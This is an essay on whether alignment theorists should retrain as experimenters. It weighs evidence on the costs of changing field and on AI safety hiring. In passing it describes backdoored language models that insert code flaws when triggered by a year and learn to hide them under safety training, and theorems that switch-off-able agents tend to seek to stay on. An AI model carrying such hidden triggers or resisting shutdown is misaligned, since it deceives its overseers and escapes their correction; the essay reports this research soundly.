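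In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer thought the working paper under-explored the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also wondered whether the rewards come later and whether journals were the right unit. These last two objections have fairly good answers. The penalty looks similar whether one counts citations over two, five or ten years, and it remains when broad fields replace journals in the formula. The first objection is stronger, because a hit rate doesn't measure benefits that never lead to citations.

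Editors and referees might also rate outsiders' papers lower regardless of quality. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* gives some reason to doubt that they do so routinely. It reports only modest associations between mixing fields and journals' evaluations, and their direction depended on the kind of mixing. But that evidence concerns papers that combine fields, and a logician's first machine learning paper might be a beginner's work entirely within machine learning.

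### Researchers pushed out and pulled in

Even comparing papers by the same person can mislead, because someone may change subject after running out of ideas, and her next papers would then have done badly even if she had stayed in her field. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for researchers who moved because of something outside their control.

They compared scientists who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers before its retraction, but were not among its authors, with a control group who had cited other papers from the same journal and year and had published at a similar rate. The retraction meant that the first group could no longer rely on some of the work they were building on. Afterward, those who had cited the retracted paper more than once made pivots 0.037 larger than the controls did, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points relative to the controls. Among all who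 had cited it at least once, pivots were 0.025 larger and the hit rate fell by 0.4 points, again relative to the controls.

The loss was large for such small moves. Scaled up, it is nearly 2 percentage points for each 0.1 of pivot, more than four times the slope when the same person changes subject in the ordinary way. Perhaps people choose their own moves well and do badly when forced. But the scaling assumes that a retraction harms later papers only by making scientists move. It could also harm those who stay, by making their whole topic less popular.

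A smaller test gives more reason to suspect this. In 2015 a team of psychologists tried to reproduce 100 published findings and failed with 64 of them. The 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the findings that failed moved by an extra 0.014, on a scale where 1 is a full pivot, and their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. If moving caused the whole fall, a full pivot would lower the chance of a hit by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, but it looks as though the failed replications also hurt these researchers in other ways. The retraction test is good evidence that scientists who had to move did worse afterwards, but weaker evidence about how much of the decline was due to moving.

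The pandemic instead pulled researchers towards a subject. Papers from 2020 hadn't had time to gather many citations, so Hill and colleagues gave each one an expected hit rate, based on how often earlier papers in the same journal had become hits. Demand helped COVID papers get into better journals than other papers with pivots of the same size, but the COVID papers' expected hit rate was still 61% lower for the largest pivots than for the smallest. However, larger pivots went with worse journals in only about 60% of fields for COVID papers, compared with about 90% for other papers that year. Some of these fields had only a few dozen COVID papers, so chance may explain part of the difference.

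This test is the closest to the mathematician's situation, because the new subject was urgent and well funded, and nobody had years of experience with that virus. Scientists who knew related viruses still did better than those who didn't.

Larger teams, new collaborators and grants did not remove the penalty. COVID papers had on average 1.5 more authors than was normal in their fields, and their authors worked with new collaborators unusually often. Bigger teams and new collaborators were both associated with more impact, but larger pivots still did worse within each group, and among papers both with and without grants. Early-career researchers also faced the penalty. Among researchers who had published at the same rate, the loss from a full pivot was 5.0 percentage points in the first three years of a career and 3.1 points after ten. In a different comparison, the penalty was slightly steeper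 for older researchers, so career stage probably doesn't matter much.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a similar pattern among PhD applicants. Those who change discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions, and those who then enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. These students had little reputation or specialised knowledge to lose, so the difficulty must lie partly in what they had yet to learn, or in how well they seemed to fit. The paper also gives suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline removes about three-quarters of the admissions disadvantage, though a good letter may help a newcomer get admitted without making her any better at the work.

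### American mathematicians after 1992

The pivot study covers all of science, but the collapse of the Soviet Union provides evidence about mathematicians in particular. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1992, and around a third eventually settled in the United States. They were concentrated in certain subjects. Differential equations, for example, made up almost 18% of Soviet papers in the late 1980s and about 5% of American ones. Americans who worked on differential equations suddenly had many accomplished new competitors, while their colleagues in other subjects were barely affected.

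Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, used the publication records of American mathematicians to see who changed subject. They began with a simple rule. Suppose a mathematician's work is worth *P* in her present field and *Q* in another, and that moving costs *C*. She chose her present field, so *P* was greater than *Q*. If the value of her work there then changes by *g*, she moves only if

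*P* + *g* < *Q* − *C*.

Because *P* started out larger than *Q*, this requires *g* to be less than −*C*. The value has to fall by more than the full penalty for moving, and by even more for anyone who strongly preferred her old field.

Short timelines lower the value of slow theory and may raise the value of experiments by some amount *h*. A theorist should move only if *h* − *g* is greater than *C* + (*P* − *Q*). In other words, the value of experiments relative to theory must rise by more than her original advantage in theory plus the cost of leaving it. This rule assumes that she chose theory for its results. If she chose it because she loves proofs, her choice is no evidence that *P* was greater than *Q*.

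Many of the affected Americans moved to other subjects. Mathematicians who had started in a Soviet-dominated subject used to write 30–35% of their later papers outside such subjects, and by 2005 the share was about 50%. Their first paper outside those subjects took a long time to appear.

| Average wait before the next paper, in years | Before 1992 | After 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in Soviet-dominated subjects | 0.8 | 0.8 |
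| Stayed in other subjects | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Started in a Soviet-dominated subject, first paper outside | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Started in another subject, first paper in a Soviet-dominated one | 2.2 | 3.4 |

The five-year figure exaggerates how much moving delays publication, because people who publish rarely have long waits between papers whatever they work on. Borjas and Doran also compared waits within each mathematician's own career. Before 1992, the wait for a first paper outside the Soviet-dominated subjects was about 0.8 years longer than the same person's other waits. Afterwards it was about 2.1 years longer. For moves in the opposite direction, the extra wait grew only from about 0.7 to 1.2 years. The extra wait therefore grew by about a year more for people leaving the Soviet-dominated subjects than for people entering them.

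One likely reason is that many people with the same training were trying to leave one narrow area at once, and would have been competing for the same openings elsewhere. But the cause could also run the other way. Competition from the newcomers may have made it harder to publish, and a long gap in publications may then have persuaded people to try something new. Borjas and Doran say their data can't separate the two explanations.

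For the mathematician, 0.8 years is close to the year of retraining assumed for Ana, while 2.1 years is longer than the twenty months at which no deadline made the switch worthwhile. People may do useful work while waiting for a publication, and some of the wait is time spent with referees. But these people moved from one part of mathematics to another, and didn't have to learn to run an experiment.

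The extra wait was shorter for mathematicians who had published a lot before 1992, but they were also the least likely to change fields, and the most prolific 1% hardly moved at all. Borjas and Doran argue that the best mathematicians stayed because they learned more from their new Soviet colleagues than they lost by competing with them. So if the strongest theorists stay in alignment theory, that doesn't necessarily mean they would be bad at other work.

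The influx also affected people who stayed. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), the same two economists found that Americans whose work overlapped with that of the arrivals became less productive and wrote fewer outstanding papers. Some moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The arrivals' papers roughly made up for the loss, so the country's total output did not increase much. University posts and readers' attention were limited, and the arrivals competed with Americans for both.

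Alignment research has money for new posts, which should make displacement less severe, but according to interviews by MATS, it is short of senior people who can supervise. If fifty theorists start studying the inner workings of language models this year, they will compete for the same few supervisors, and the fiftieth will add less than the first. A theorist who expects many colleagues to switch therefore has a reason to move early or to choose a less popular area.

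### What it takes to redirect a scientist

Funders who want theorists to change course might offer them money. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to get biomedical scientists to do this. The US National Institutes of Health mostly funds projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also sets aside money for topics it chooses. Myers compared the text of its calls for applications on those topics with scientists' earlier publications and looked at who applied.

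A topic's closeness to a scientist's previous work mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the research, reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Getting a scientist to shift topic by one standard deviation took about a fourfold increase in funding. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year.

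One standard deviation is a short distance, which Myers illustrates with a group that had tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine in the same species. An average one would be a vaccine for a monkey relative of HIV, which might not look much different to an outsider. Myers estimates that the group would need four times the expected funding to find the HIV-like project as attractive as the dengue one.

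These figures measure what scientists will accept to change field, not how well they perform afterwards. Scientists are reluctant to move partly because of equipment, since a single instrument in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000, and partly because of taste. A theorist owns no such instruments, and one who believes that powerful AI is three years away has a reason to move besides the grant, so she may need much less money. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants seemed to be more productive, perhaps by enough to outweigh the added expense. This is evidence against the idea that targeted grants attract only scientists with nothing better to do, and it suggests that a funder could attract good theorists by asking for work close to what they already do.

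### Mathematicians in wartime

Mathematicians have changed subject in an emergency before. In late 1942 the US government set up the Applied Mathematics Panel under Warren Weaver. It hired groups at Columbia, New York University, Brown and elsewhere to work on problems for the armed forces, and they undertook almost 200 studies by the end of the war. Their results could help the war effort only if they came before the war ended, and the mathematicians didn't know when that would be.

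One of the best-known results came from Abraham Wald, in the statistics group at Columbia. The navy tested ammunition by firing a fixed number of rounds, which wasted rounds when the first few made the answer obvious. In March 1943 Wald's colleagues Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis asked whether a test that could stop early might do better. By April Wald had a rule for when to stop. After each round, the tester works out how probable the results so far would be if the batch were bad, and divides this by how probable they would be if it were good. The tester rejects the batch if this ratio rises above an upper limit, accepts it if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise fires another round. This typically takes about half as many rounds as a fixed test of the same reliability.

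Wald worked fast, but he needed very little retraining. After a doctorate in geometry, he had spent much of the 1930s moving into economics and statistics, so he was already an expert in the relevant subject when he got the navy's problem. Richard Courant's group in New York studied explosions and shock waves using differential equations, which Courant had worked on for decades.

Others moved further from their subjects. Hassler Whitney, a topologist, and Saunders Mac Lane, an algebraist, worked at Columbia on how to aim guns from moving aircraft. Mac Lane continued his own research with Samuel Eilenberg alongside the war work. The gunnery work was still mathematics, though much of it was more elementary than they were used to, and other people built and fired the guns. Someone who left algebra to build gunsights would be a closer match for a theorist who retrains as an experimenter.

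The panel's record is therefore encouraging about a different move from the one in premise 4. It shows that mathematicians can be useful quickly when someone brings them a well-defined practical problem and they can keep using their main skill. Even then, Weaver later wrote, a good many mathematicians, some of them very able, were unsuited to working in teams, at speed, on other people's problems. The famous cases are also the successful ones, and there is no comparable war effort without the panel against which to measure its effect.

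The mathematician could look for the same arrangement in alignment, with an experimental team that has a mathematical problem it can't solve. It's unclear how many teams have such problems, but she could find out by asking around for a few weeks, whereas retraining would take a year.

### How much of this carries over to alignment

Citations are an imperfect measure of how much alignment research improves safety. A paper can be widely read and make nobody safer, and a newcomer's useful result may go uncited because people in her new field have never heard of her. But the pivot penalty also appears in other measures. Hill and colleagues found that patents with larger pivots went with a smaller rise in the company's share price on the day of issue. They also followed more than a million preprints. Almost all of those with the smallest pivots became published articles within five years, but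 only about two-thirds of those with the largest did. Neither investors nor referees were measuring a reduction in risk, but work that impressed both of them less is probably less useful for safety too.

The formula may work poorly in machine learning, where most important papers appear at conferences. Publication databases treat each year's proceedings as a separate journal, so a researcher who never changes subject can seem to pivot every year. Hill and colleagues found a penalty in all but ten of the 153 fields they checked. The three largest exceptions were fairly small branches of computing, and the bigger branches showed the usual penalty.

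The study also leaves open what happens to people who move and stay in their new field. A pivot measures how far a paper is from its author's previous three years of work, so it shrinks as new work accumulates. Suppose the mathematician wrote three theory papers in the last three years, all citing only one journal, and now writes experimental papers that all cite only another. Her first experimental paper has a pivot of 1, her second has a pivot of 1 − 1/√10, or about 0.68, and her fourth, which follows three papers of each kind, has a pivot of about 0.29. If her impact recovered at the same rate, the penalty would mostly fall on her first few papers. But nobody knows whether it would, because the pivot only measures changes in what she cites, and she might learn the new field more slowly than her citations change. A few weak papers hardly matter if she has ten years left, but they could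 be most of what she produces if she has three.

A newcomer to alignment should have less to catch up on than a newcomer to organic chemistry. The penalty for changing field has grown over the past five decades in most fields, as one would expect if newcomers had more and more to learn before contributing. Experiments on large language models have only a few years of literature behind them, and some of it is already out of date. The practical skills, such as knowing when a training run has gone wrong or when a surprising result is a bug, are older and harder to learn from papers. The COVID papers suggest that experience may matter even when the subject is new, because the virus was new to everyone and experience with related viruses still helped.

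The 40% figure is therefore a rough guide at best, but we can use it in Ana's calculation. With three years left and one of them spent retraining, she should switch if a unit of theory is worth less than 0.44 units of empirical work. If her experiments after retraining are worth 40% less than the 4 units a year originally assumed, the threshold falls to 0.27. At the value of 0.3 used earlier, she would now stay in theory. If a unit of theory that late is worth only 0.1 units of empirical work, she should switch despite the 40% loss.

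## Alignment researchers who moved from theory to experiments

Several well-known experimenters in AI alignment began as theorists, and in the clearest cases they had a notable result within about a year of moving. That is faster than the pivot penalty would suggest, but these people chose to move, most already had some practical experience, and theorists whose moves went badly are much harder to find.

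### Four theorists who took up experiments

Jan Leike wrote his doctoral thesis on AIXI, an idealised intelligent agent devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but people can prove theorems about it. The choice of programming language determines which programs count as short, and in 2015 Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice can make AIXI stick to a bad policy indefinitely. Leike told the Future of Life Institute, in *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*, that AIXI had seemed a great starting point in 2012, before deep learning took off, because nobody knew what approach might lead to general intelligence.

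Jan Leike finished his PhD in 2016, spent six months at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and then joined DeepMind to do empirical safety research, according to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI at about the same time. He had trained in theoretical computer science at Berkeley and written proposals for how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In June 2017, they and four colleagues published a way to train AI on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. OpenAI later used the same approach to train models to summarize Reddit posts.

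Alex Turner's theoretical work was on whether AI systems would seek power. He defined the power an agent has in a situation *s* as

((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R* is a random reward function, *V*(*s*) is the most reward an agent could collect starting from *s*, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over reward functions. Turner, whose thesis contained 281 theorems, proved that in many environments where someone can switch the agent off, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to stay on and keep its options open.

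Turner is now ambivalent about these papers and sometimes fantasises about retracting one of them. They treat the reward as the agent's goal, but a system trained with rewards may not end up pursuing reward. In 2022 he and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, an informal account in which a trained network has many goals, each active in particular situations. At the end of that year he switched to experiments because AI was moving quickly and he was tired of arguing online. Another researcher, Andrew Critch, had also advised him to use his ideas to do something other people couldn't, then wait for them to ask how.

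Turner's first result took weeks. In January 2023 he examined a small network that guided a mouse through a maze towards cheese. He compared the network's internal activity with and without the cheese, subtracted the difference while the network ran, and found that the mouse largely ignored the cheese. His team then tried a similar method on a language model, GPT-2-XL. They took the model's activity on the word "Love", subtracted its activity on "Hate", and added the result while the model generated text, which made the text more positive. Turner credits the idea to shard theory, which suggested that one could turn a single goal up or down without changing the others, and the power-seeking theorems played no obvious part.

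Evan Hubinger, who studied mathematics and computer science, was the lead author of the influential 2019 paper on inner optimisation, the danger that a model acquires unintended goals. He spent three years at MIRI and moved to Anthropic in January 2023. He wrote in *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (2023) that "things are heating up" and that he wanted to be closer to the action, but would split his time between theory and experiments. A year later he and a large team published an experiment on a danger his theory had described. They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on examples meant to provoke it sometimes taught the models to hide it better.

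| Researcher | Earlier theory | Move | First notable experimental result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | AIXI | 2016 | Learning from human choices, June 2017 | About a year |
| Christiano | Algorithms, supervision of advanced AI | By early 2017 | The same paper | Months |
| Turner | Power-seeking, shard theory | End of 2022 | Steering a maze network, January 2023 | Weeks |
| Hubinger | Inner optimisation | January 2023 | Models with hidden behaviour, January 2024 | A year |

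Neel Nanda is a less exact match because he had a mathematics degree from Cambridge but no programme of theoretical research to give up when he began studying the inner workings of models. His training was still useful in 2022, when he worked out how a small network added two numbers and took the remainder after dividing by 113. The network used sines and cosines to turn addition into rotation around a circle, which a mathematician is well placed to recognise.

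At least three of the four researchers in the table weren't beginners when they moved. ML Anthology's *Leike, Jan* lists a 2017 paper with experiments on AIXI-like agents. Turner tested one of his theoretical ideas in a complex simulated environment in 2020. Hubinger had designed a programming language and worked on a paper with Anthropic before he joined. He had also said in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that he expected to keep collaborating with OpenAI and DeepMind. The mathematician, who works on proofs about idealised reasoners, may have nothing comparable, so for her a year looks more like a good outcome than a typical one.

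### Researchers who went back to theory

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center to work on theory. Jacob Hilton joined him there in 2023, after a longer detour. Hilton had a doctorate in set theory and then spent several years doing experiments at OpenAI. In 2022 he and two colleagues measured what happens when a model trains too hard on predicted human approval, the problem OpenAI had met with its summaries. They let *d* stand for a measure of how far the model had moved from where it started. When the model simply generated many answers and kept the one with the highest predicted score, the true score closely followed

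*d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β are constants that depend on the set-up. The true score rises until *d* reaches α/2β and then falls. So Hilton was a productive experimenter, with a result that other experimenters use, and he still chose theory afterwards.

Geoffrey Irving made the same move more recently. According to 80,000 Hours, he did early work on alignment theory and experiments on production models. He was also chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In 2026 he co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that combines theory with experiments. Its founders think superintelligence may arrive in the next few years, which is roughly the mathematician's timeline, and they concluded that theory needs more people.

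Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas, spent 2022 to 2024 on leave at OpenAI, where he devised a hidden watermark for AI-written text. Suppose the model gives word *i* a probability *pᵢ* of coming next. A secret key and the preceding words produce a random-looking number *rᵢ* between 0 and 1 for each word, and the model writes the word with the largest *rᵢ*^(1/*pᵢ*). To anyone without the key, each word still comes up with its usual probability. Someone with the key can check whether the chosen words have suspiciously high values of *r*. An engineer at OpenAI built a prototype, but the company had not released it by August 2024, and Aaronson returned to his university. The method was elegant and quick to devise, but it addressed the misuse of AI more than alignment, and OpenAI, not Aaronson, decided whether to use it.

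The public record contains few clear failures, though researchers who took up experiments and got nowhere have less reason to write about it. MIRI's engineering-heavy programme of 2017 is one, but it wasn't an attempt to experiment on ordinary models. In *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*, Lawrence Chan judged most of his early work on inferring people's values from their behaviour "basically useless", but he was describing the work he left behind. He had come to value fast feedback from experiments much more and conceptual work slightly less.

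### Why these careers don't give a success rate

A theorist who retrained, published a few unremarkable papers and left the field would be hard to find, so the four successes could have come from ten attempts or a hundred. There are also fewer results than researchers, because Leike and Christiano shared one.

The four also chose when to move. Turner had a theory that suggested an experiment, and Hubinger had been thinking for years about the danger he went on to test. Someone who leaves theory because it looks too slow may have no such experiment in mind. Most of the experimental work they took up was also new. In 2017 hardly anyone had trained modern AI systems on human choices, and in early 2023 few people were steering language models by editing their internal activity. Someone who co-wrote MATS's 2024 report on hiring compared alignment to physics just after relativity, when, as Paul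 Dirac is said to have remarked, second-rate physicists could do first-rate work. Parts of alignment may still be like that, but with thousands of people graduating from research fellowships each year, someone presumably does the easy experiments sooner.

Training programmes can report success rates because they know how many people they took in. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have been through its fellowship since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from it. MATS says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organisations, although *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that MATS may place people unusually well. These figures are encouraging about newcomers in general, but they don't separate theorists from engineers, and both programmes choose people they expect to do well and give them expert mentors. Coefficient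 Giving says it has seen many researchers switch into safety and produce impactful work, but doesn't say how many tried.

A fair comparison would start with everyone who was doing theoretical alignment research on some date, say the end of 2021, and follow those who moved to empirical work, those who stayed and those who left the field. It would match each person who moved with someone who didn't but had a similar record, coding experience and views about timelines. Experts would judge the later work without knowing who had moved. The comparison would be better still if an outside event decided who moved. For example, a fellowship for empirical work could track the theorists it only just accepted and those it only just rejected.

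Alignment theory may be too small a field for a study to measure the effect of moving to empirical work. Suppose that 30% of theorists who stay produce a result that others use, and that moving cuts this to 18%, the same 40% loss as in the last version of Ana's calculation. A study would need about 195 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. There have probably never been that many alignment theorists in total, so a study could reliably detect only a much larger effect.

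MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024, but this didn't push the researchers into experiments, so it offers little evidence about what happens when theorists switch. Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, who all worked on agent foundations at MIRI, have regrouped at Resolution to continue that work. Their colleague Jeremy Gillen wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that this work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally a higher priority. He still thinks the problem is worth chipping away at. These researchers had strong practical reasons to retrain but didn't, perhaps because they expected to gain little from it.

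### Full retraining, partial moves and policy

The mathematician has at least three ways to move, and they use different amounts of what she knows. She can *fully retrain* as an experimenter who could work on any team's problems. She can make a *partial move*, where she keeps doing theory but chooses theory that someone can use to decide which experiment to run or what to measure. Or she can go into *policy or public communication*.

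Full retraining makes the least use of a researcher's theoretical training. Leike's advice, as summarised in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), was to take a degree in computer science and mathematics, publish a paper, and only then start a doctorate. A trained mathematician can skip much of that, but only the part she already knows. Her judgement about which questions matter seems to remain useful. Hubinger's experiment was interesting because of the theory behind it, and he had a large team to help carry it out.

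Daniel Murfet moved partway from theory to experiments. He was a tenured mathematician at the University of Melbourne, with expertise in algebraic geometry and mathematical logic, when Timaeus launched in October 2023 with him as research director. Timaeus is a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment. Murfet left academia in early 2025, according to MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, and now works at Resolution.

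A simple case shows what the theory measures. Suppose a network has one adjustable number, *w*, and its error is *w*². The values of *w* that keep the error below a small amount ε form an interval of width 2ε^(1/2). If the error is *w*⁴, the interval has width 2ε^(1/4), which is much wider when ε is small. The exponent, 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second, is the *learning coefficient*, λ. A smaller λ means that more settings of the network work almost as well as the best one. With *n* training examples, an ideal Bayesian learner favours solutions that make

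*n* × *L* + λ log *n*

small, where *L* is the average error. When *n* is small, a crude solution with a low λ can win. As *n* grows, the error counts for more, and the learner may switch quite abruptly to a more accurate solution with a higher λ.

Real networks learn by gradient descent and aren't ideal Bayesian learners, so it was unclear whether measuring λ would reveal anything about them. Murfet and his collaborators found a way to estimate λ and tracked it as a small language model trained. In February 2024 they reported that they could use it to divide training into stages that matched changes in what the model could do. The model first learned which words tend to follow which, and later learned to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in the text. Without the theory, nobody would have had a reason to measure λ. The result came four months after Timaeus launched, but Murfet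 had been publishing on deep learning since 2020, so the move took years if one counts the preparation.

Philosophers can make a similar move. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a 2026 job advertisement, asks for people who can connect philosophical analysis to experiments. In one proposed project, a philosopher would separate the several things people mean by honesty and work out which one a model should have. Experiments would test which one it has learned and how training changes it. The ability to run experiments is welcome but not required.

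In Ana's example, suppose she prepares for a partial move in three months and then produces 3 units of empirical work a year. Over three years, she would produce 8.25 units. If she instead retrained fully for a year and then produced 4 units a year, she would produce 8. If her output after full retraining were 40% lower, she would produce only 4.8. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a partial move can be worth more even if it produces less each year, because it starts sooner.

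Experiments can test a theory only if it describes something they can measure. Singular learning theory describes learning systems, so it has an obvious connection to neural networks, while a theorem about the choices of an ideal agent may have none. Theorists can also be tempted to keep pretending that a connection exists. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, an essay by a researcher at PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation, warns of "elegance traps", in which people with promising early results go on extending one big programme long after it has stopped producing new ideas or uses. It also criticises some theoretical projects as a thin excuse to fund a scientist's existing hobby. A theorist who makes a partial move should be able to name an experimental result that would persuade her to drop the theory.

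Partial moves also haven't yet affected the most advanced models. In its launch announcement, Resolution conceded that none of the existing theory-focused nonprofits had changed how deep learning works at the frontier, and said that doing so within two or three years would be immensely challenging. Murfet's approach has progressed from a maze to models with billions of parameters, but it hasn't yet changed how companies train their models.

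Policy work uses a theorist's ability to make careful arguments and notice bad ones, but very little of her mathematics. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that people with policy experience were among the hardest to find. The people surveyed said one to three years of experience was plenty, which is encouraging if she expects a ten-year timeline but much less so if she expects only three years. Much of what governments need is knowledge of how they work, and interviewees told MATS that candidates can't learn this from reading alone.

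Public communication is faster to start, and mathematicians have an advantage in it because other mathematicians listen to them. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, an academic mathematician estimated that talking to colleagues had led about twenty of them to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 5%. The mathematician also wrote that leading researchers were joining OpenAI without having considered the danger for five minutes, and that it would be much easier to talk them out of joining than to get them to do alignment research. The conversations with colleagues depended on personal trust, so they might not scale. In the same discussion, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to do agent foundations research at MIRI, doubted that one could usefully direct mathematicians to the parts of alignment that matter, and suggested research on increasing human intelligence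 instead.

A theorist who specializes in proofs therefore uses the most of her training if she moves only partly into empirical work, provided her theory applies to real models. A philosopher might use as much of his training in policy or communication as in a job like the one Resolution advertised. Full retraining makes most sense for a theorist who has already done some experiments, or whose theory has no connection to anything measurable.

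### What employers say they lack

MATS divides people who work on alignment into three types. Connectors start new lines of research, Iterators run experiments, and Amplifiers have enough technical knowledge to follow the research but mostly manage people and projects or explain the work to others. MATS's 2024 report names Christiano, Hubinger and Turner as Connectors, and Nanda as an Iterator.

Three of the four theorists in the table succeeded as Connectors, the type that employers wanted least in 2024. Many of the people MATS interviewed that year asked for something like fifty more Iterators, ten Amplifiers and one or two Connectors. Small organisations usually form around one Connector's idea and have little use for a second Connector. One interviewee said there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Most organisations would still make an exception for an experienced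 researcher with a record of good ideas. Christiano in 2017 fits that description better than a logician who has just finished an online course in machine learning.

By late 2025, some AI companies wanted people who were a mixture of Connector and Iterator. Growing demand for Connectors helps the mathematician only if employers can recognise her as one. MATS found that the most widely trusted way to identify a good Connector was weeks of conversation with several experts. Iterators are easier to judge because they have papers and code to count. But even people with strong technical backgrounds can need six months or more of training to become useful Iterators in AI safety.

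Amplifiers have been in demand throughout. A co-author of the 2024 report estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators and deserves credit for about half their work, so the manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees if nobody could have hired those Iterators otherwise. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that finding Amplifiers was the easy gain in building the field. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026) also asked for more mid-career managers and for people willing to support others' research. A theorist in such a job would use her understanding of the field but almost none of her proofs, and several employers told MATS that people with strong research vision tend not to be willing to compromise.

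BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found the same preference as MATS for people who need little supervision. A senior theorist may qualify, but if she retrains as an experimenter, she will be junior for a while, at least in the skills the job requires.

### How many newcomers the field can take

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 vacancies at eight safety organisations on 17 June. Four of them (about 6%) were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title. The count excludes the leading AI companies and any jobs that organisations fill through personal contacts. The people MATS interviewed put most weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a safety researcher whose judgement they knew, either of which would count for much more than a strong letter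 from a famous logician.

Resolution is probably the best current employer for a theorist, and it has the money to grow. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on both successful hiring and computing needs. At its launch, Resolution aimed for the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. A later advertisement on the Effective Altruism *Opportunities Board* described it as growing to more than 60 in six months.

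Yet a mathematician leaving an academic post for AI safety reported in 2026 that Resolution's learning theory team had stopped taking new applications because it already had too many, and that its hiring managers were spending their time on less developed areas. This is one applicant's account, and the pause may have been brief, but it fits the organisation's stated plans. Resolution said at its launch that it didn't intend to recruit people who still needed substantial mentorship, and acknowledged that its hiring of experienced researchers might leave those people with fewer opportunities elsewhere. Learning theory is also the most natural area for mathematicians making a partial move, so many of them are likely to apply to the same few teams.

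The mathematician has other options. Timaeus advertised research jobs in spring 2026 that didn't require deep knowledge of singular learning theory. Gillen's team plans to hire interns and junior researchers, though only after it has recruited more experienced people. MATS accepts mathematicians and runs separate ten-week tracks for theory and experiments. Some employers told MATS that they would like to use four-week trials to judge candidates. A trial like that, or an informal project of the same length with an experimental team, would take about 3% of her three years, compared with a third for full retraining, which wouldn't guarantee her a position.

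## How AI research tools change what human theorists do best

Comparative advantage depends on who else can do the work. Ana had a comparative advantage in theory because she gave up less than Ben did to work on it. The mathematician now competes with AI systems that write code, run experiments and prove theorems, often for a few dollars an hour. Even if they were better than her at everything, she would still have a comparative advantage in something, because computing power is limited and is best used where AI's lead over her is largest. That leaves her the work where AI's lead is smallest, or where AI is still behind, which may not be the kind of theory she has been doing.

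### How much retraining coding agents save

METR measures an AI model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimates this by testing models on many tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

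The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that getting from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than getting from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

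Everyday research is messier than a benchmark. OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But its agents are unreliable on much shorter tasks. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they finish 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, when a trained model produces its answers.

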